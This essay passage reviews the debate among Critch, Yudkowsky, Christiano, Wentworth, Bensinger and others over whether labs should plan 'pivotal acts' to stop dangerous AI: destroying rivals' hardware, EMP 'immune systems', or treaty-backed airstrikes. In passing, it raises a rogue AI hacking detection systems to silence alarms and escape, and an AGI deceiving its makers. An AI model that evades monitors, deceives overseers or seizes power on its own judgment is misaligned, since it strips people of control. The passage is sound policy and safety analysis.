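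The essay concludes that these conditions probably hold, because the attacker chooses where to attack and the defender has to be strong everywhere. Even if defence had the advantage for a while, new AI could invent new weapons within months. One reader objected that Russia could choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine and still failed to crush it. A partial reply is that most aggressors want to conquer their enemies rather than annihilate them, while an unaligned AI might be willing to annihilate them.

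If the essay is right, Christiano's three channels aren't enough, and someone has to stop dangerous AI from being built. That doesn't mean a lab should do it. The essay allows that a state or a coalition of states could do it instead, which would avoid much of Christiano's objection to a lab having overwhelming power.

Like Christiano, Kosoy dislikes the term "pivotal act", which carries too many assumptions and tends to start unproductive political arguments. Kosoy prefers "AI defense system", which leaves open whether the system is one machine or many, and whether it acts once or continuously. Yudkowsky's technical requirement still applies, since somebody has to align an AI capable enough to protect people from unaligned ones.

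## Critch's objection to planning such an act, and the replies

Andrew Critch thinks an AI lab shouldn't plan to stop dangerous AI by force, even if somebody has to do it. In *Pivotal Act Intentions*, he objects mainly to the years of preparation, and less to the act. A lab that intends to shut down its competitors has to recruit people for that purpose, and the plan changes how its staff and rivals behave long before the lab has an AI that could carry it out.

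Critch's objection covers any plan that violates other people's property rights or the norms of public communication, or threatens to, even if it hurts no one. His examples are hacking competitors to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, generating media campaigns that get them shut down by legal means, and showing off a powerful weapon until they agree to shut down.

### What the intention does

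The problems begin with hiring, because the lab needs people who will accept a very hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to work with other organisations in good faith, and those organisations notice this and stop supporting the lab.

The team's hostility then spreads to its own members. As the team grows, they know each other less well, and some leave for the institutions they were supposed to be fighting. A new employee who questions the plan starts to look like someone who might betray it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch describes the chief executive's worry that an engineer willing to break into other companies for the greater good may have their own idea of what that is, and may one day walk out with the AI on a thumb drive.

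If the lab obtains a powerful technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it at once, before competitors can shut the lab down or defend themselves. Critch thinks this could lead them to do something rash that makes extinction more likely.

Rivals will hear about the plan from people who change jobs. Critch expects these rivals to race harder, because whoever wins keeps some control over the future and gets to apply their own theory of how to make AI safe. He also expects them to fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure them, and to take more risks out of desperation.

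Critch is predicting all of this, and he offers no example of a lab where it happened. The most direct challenge was to his claim about racing. One commenter said labs already have so many reasons to race that intending a pivotal act hardly adds any. That may be true of the speed of the race, but fear of attack could still make it more reckless. A company that expects a rival to destroy its datacentres could lose everything, not just the money it would lose by coming second in a commercial race, so it has more reason to cut corners on safety.

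Christiano objects to a lab having the power to carry out a pivotal act, which would be just as threatening if the lab gained it by accident. The harms Critch describes come from planning the act, so they can arise even in a lab that never becomes powerful. A lab can avoid most of them by not adopting the plan, but good intentions would not remove the threat that concerns Christiano.

### The argument Critch rejects

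Critch had heard the same argument for pivotal acts from dozens of people. Some were joking, or said so when he pressed them, but at least a dozen meant it. He was relieved that the successful labs of 2022, among them OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, didn't seem to agree with them. The argument in *Pivotal Act Intentions* has three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
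2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two steps, but would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". That change makes the gap before the third step easy to see, because the lab is only one of the actors that could stop the other projects. Critch expects a lab to develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. The lab can show these to neutral, influential people who didn't believe they were possible, and those people can help bring in regulation. He also thinks the industry should contribute advice and infrastructure rather than leave everything to governments.

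Critch is right that the third step doesn't follow logically from the first two. Believers can repair the argument by adding a premise that nobody else will act in time. One commenter said that believers already think this. They imagine a world like the present one, in which most organisations aren't worried about extinction, and telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't make it care. As the commenter put it, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." On this reading, believers are pessimistic about institutions, and Critch has to show that their pessimism is wrong.

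### Emergency powers and the "AI immune system"

Critch does want somebody to be able to destroy AI hardware. He separates two proposals, which he labels A for "Alright" and B for "Bad":

- **Idea A:** Humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that disables electronics.
- **Idea B:** AGI labs should be the ones planning to build them.

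The emergencies might include an AGI that has leaked onto the internet or a country that is developing AGI irresponsibly. Critch accepts Idea A because disabling chips does less damage than explosives or mass brainwashing. He rejects Idea B partly for the reasons above and partly because the lab would rely on its AGI to design or carry out the attack. He says invading other people's property is already dangerous, and using an AGI that might be deceiving its makers would make it more dangerous.

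Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, describes how many actors could together make a change as large as a pivotal act. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, is much more secure and a network of EMP emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. If some companies designed the emitters and various states installed them on their own territory, he would call it a "pivotal process", although the finished system might be identical.

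He thinks the process would be safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because no group would look as if it were about to transform everything alone. He doesn't predict success. He concedes that the process involves "a ton of coordination problems" and that the immune system he proposes needs many more details before it would protect anyone.

### "Go get gain-of-function banned"

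Yudkowsky replied to both posts. In the LessWrong comments on the first, he called Idea A "obviously impossible in real life" and promised to change how he talks about pivotal acts if Critch could make it happen. He suggested that Critch first try something vastly simpler, a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, spelled out the same comparison with gain-of-function research. The world has plenty of ideas for regulating that research and plenty of frightening demonstrations of it, but no ban. AI should be even harder to regulate, because its worst problems are difficult to notice, while everybody knows what a plague is, and because it offers enormous profits that gain-of-function research doesn't.

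Critch replied that, as a detached observer, he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, but that giving up on mainstream institutions wasn't productive. He pointed to his post *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts*, which argues that people who spent years warning about AI, and met with indifference or scorn, have wrongly concluded that institutions will never listen, even though the case for worrying gets easier to make as AI improves. He compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the habit of blaming someone's behaviour on their character when it depends on their circumstances.

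In the comments there, Critch also answered the comparison with viruses by saying that he expects AI to affect the world more than synthetic biology over about ten years, and so to create better opportunities for persuasion than even COVID did. A commenter replied that changing what people say is much easier than changing what institutions do, and gave the climate movement as an example.

Looking back on the year after Critch's post, Wentworth said he should probably lose some credit as a forecaster because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping work on more capable AI, though he still didn't expect a ban.

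### Whether sharing the work removes the coercion

Yudkowsky replied more sharply to Critch's immune system idea. Under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he raised questions that Critch had left out. He asked how "the world global dictatorship running the electromagnetic pulse emitters" would monitor every computer on Earth, what violence Critch envisioned against countries that refused, whether drones would kill their leaders, and who would control the drones.

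Other commenters raised similar practical problems. A program that can recognise a rogue AI must be complicated and frequently updated, so it can probably be hacked. The rogue AI could then silence the alarm and move to computers beyond the emitters' reach. One commenter believed that even a non-nuclear EMP device needs an explosive warhead. If so, the "emitters" are more like missiles, and a false alarm means launching one. If the suspected AI is in China or Russia, someone has to decide whether to fire into a nuclear-armed country.

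Sharing the work removes some of the coercion, because a state that installs emitters on its own territory has agreed to them. It may still force companies and citizens to comply, but it does that with every law. If a state refuses and the others leave it alone, a rogue AI can operate there. If they don't, they have to use force against a country that never consented. Critch's Idea A includes emergencies caused by an irresponsible nation, so he must accept such force at least sometimes.

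For those states, a pivotal process mainly changes who authorises the force. That still answers much of Christiano's objection, because no single company ends up with power over everyone. Who authorises the force also matters to Critch. He had originally written of supporting "legitimate" regulation, and a commenter complained that officials could use the word to condemn whatever they dislike. Critch agreed and changed the wording to "a broader base of consensual actors". His edit suggests that he cares more about how many of the affected parties agree than about whether the people in charge hold official positions. By that standard, a treaty among most of the world's states is far better than action by a lab, though still imperfect.

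### Is acting alone easier?

Wentworth's main complaint was that Critch had listed the downsides of planning a unilateral act without comparing them to the difficulty of achieving a shared one. He said that to prefer the shared route, you have to believe either that a unilateral act would be so bad that avoiding it justifies a much higher chance of extinction, or that aiming for a unilateral act wouldn't make extinction much less likely than aiming for a shared one.

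Critch answered that Wentworth was considering the act apart from the intentions that lead up to it. He argued that no lab could build such a project without causing fear and panic at other labs. Wentworth replied that he had taken those reactions into account and still thought that aiming to act alone raised the chance of carrying out a pivotal act by "multiple orders of magnitude".

Two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100, and a lab's chance can't exceed 100%, so the shared route would have at most a 1% chance. If the lab's chance is a more realistic 10%, the shared route's is at most 0.1%. To make this claim, Wentworth would need to be extremely confident that policy will fail, which is the kind of confidence Christiano complains about.

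Another commenter questioned the other half of the comparison, asking what the lab would do after melting the GPUs. The commenter argued that to stop hostile governments from rebuilding their chip factories, the lab would need an AI that could defeat every army, and would then have to govern the world or win those governments over. The commenter didn't see how this would be easier than persuading governments in the first place. Someone replied that the lab could use AI-written propaganda, or nanomachines that are very hard to eradicate and keep destroying GPUs. The commenter considered the propaganda another way of taking over the world, and expected engineers to design chips that the nanomachines wouldn't recognise.

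### Acting only if the chance arises

The blogger Scott Alexander looked for a middle position. He agreed that nobody should found the "Let's Commit A Pivotal Act AI Company", but he thought that a well-meaning team should perhaps act if it one day found that its AI could destroy all competing projects. By then the team would know that AI was moving very fast and that regulation had failed to stop the team itself. He didn't expect a norm to this effect to speed up the race, because he thought bad people would seize power regardless of the norm and good people should be equally happy for any other good team to get there first.

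This is a real improvement because it avoids recruiting a company of zealots, but it doesn't remove the fear. If every lab knows that its rivals will attack as soon as they can, each has a reason to be first, unless they all trust one another to be good. The labs plainly lack that trust, and Critch had already named disagreement over how to make AI safe as a reason to race.

Alexander mainly worried that a team might act before it was sure its own AI was aligned. He treated the decision as an ordinary cost-benefit calculation and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to err in one direction. Critch's account of the pressure to "finally make a difference" provides one, because people who have waited years for a chance to act are poor judges of whether it has come.

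### Bensinger's defence of open discussion

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to shunning people who talk about pivotal acts. He argued that even if Critch thought there was only a 10% chance that humanity would need a pivotal act, Critch should still want people to think clearly about such acts, because in those cases everyone would die if the topic were taboo. If the search for less destructive acts turned up a process that was more likely to work, Bensinger would choose that instead.

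He also pointed out in his comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a "safer" policy can mean one less likely to cause a disaster or one less likely to be followed by a disaster. Early in the pandemic, American regulators prevented harm from faulty COVID tests by blocking tests, but the lack of testing did far more damage. Similarly, a lab that rules out pivotal acts becomes less dangerous itself, but the world may become more dangerous. Bensinger expects that an AGI will destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless someone completes a pivotal act or process. Careful labs will already be slower than careless ones, so he is reluctant to burden them with anything that alignment doesn't strictly require.

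Another participant replied that on LessWrong the stigma was instead against gradual plans, which readers dismissed as naive. The participant estimated a chance of around 2–5% that a planned pivotal act would be the solution. Bensinger gave about the same odds that pivotal processes would save the future, and proposed a bargain in which each side would publicly encourage people to take the other's idea seriously.

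Outsiders can accept that bargain without weakening Critch's argument much, since a researcher who analyses pivotal acts in public isn't preparing to carry one out. The conflict is harder to avoid inside the labs, because Bensinger wants AGI projects to think the act through well in advance so that they don't rush it, and a rival could easily mistake this for the planning that Critch warns about.

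### Yudkowsky's call for a treaty

Yudkowsky proposed a moratorium in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), published in *TIME*, which gave him one day to write it. He wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The essay defends the moratorium proposal and explains what sort of force he wants used to enforce it.

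Yudkowsky wants a treaty to gather the specialised chips that run large AIs into a limited number of datacentres under international supervision, and to ban further increases in AI's general capabilities. He admits that this requires force, but he distinguishes lawful force from unlawful violence. Lawful force, at its best, comes from a few known sources and follows rules that people can learn, so they can avoid being shot by, for example, paying their taxes. Unlawful violence is unpredictable, so nobody can be sure of avoiding it.

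Critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for people to bomb datacentres. He replies that he wrote "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" in *TIME*, and that he meant a state defending an existing ban. If North Korea built an unmonitored datacentre with stolen chips, for example, he says the great powers should first warn it plainly and then, if diplomacy failed, destroy the building with conventional weapons. He thinks clear warnings make this less likely, since wars have begun because one side misread what the other would fight over.

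Yudkowsky's treaty includes his answers to questions he put to Critch in 2022. Countries that refuse get a warning and then an airstrike, and an international body monitors the chips. He also now rejects the claim that a ban would need a worldwide tyranny, pointing out that states slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without one. This isn't quite a reversal, because Critch's emitters would have to monitor every computer in the world, while the treaty covers only expensive, specialised chips, which are much easier to count.

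In the essay, he moves closer to both of his critics. He agrees with Critch that it matters who uses the force and, like Christiano, has some hope for ordinary policy, saying that politicians have turned out more sensible than he once believed. He told the backers of a national moratorium on new datacentres that an AI abroad could kill people just as easily, and they later added limits on exporting GPUs.

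They still disagree about what governments should aim for. Christiano wants aligned AI to reduce the risk step by step, which means labs keep building it, and Critch expects labs to win over outsiders by showing them new capabilities. Yudkowsky wants AI capabilities to stop increasing. He also denies that the benefits of partial measures accumulate, because he thinks shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay the same deaths slightly.

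Yudkowsky doesn't mention pivotal acts in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, so he neither repeats nor withdraws the 2022 argument there. He argues that unlawful violence can't work because if someone ruined one company or stopped one researcher, others would carry on. This doesn't show whether he still holds the 2022 argument, since a pivotal act, if a lab could perform one, would stop all the companies and researchers.
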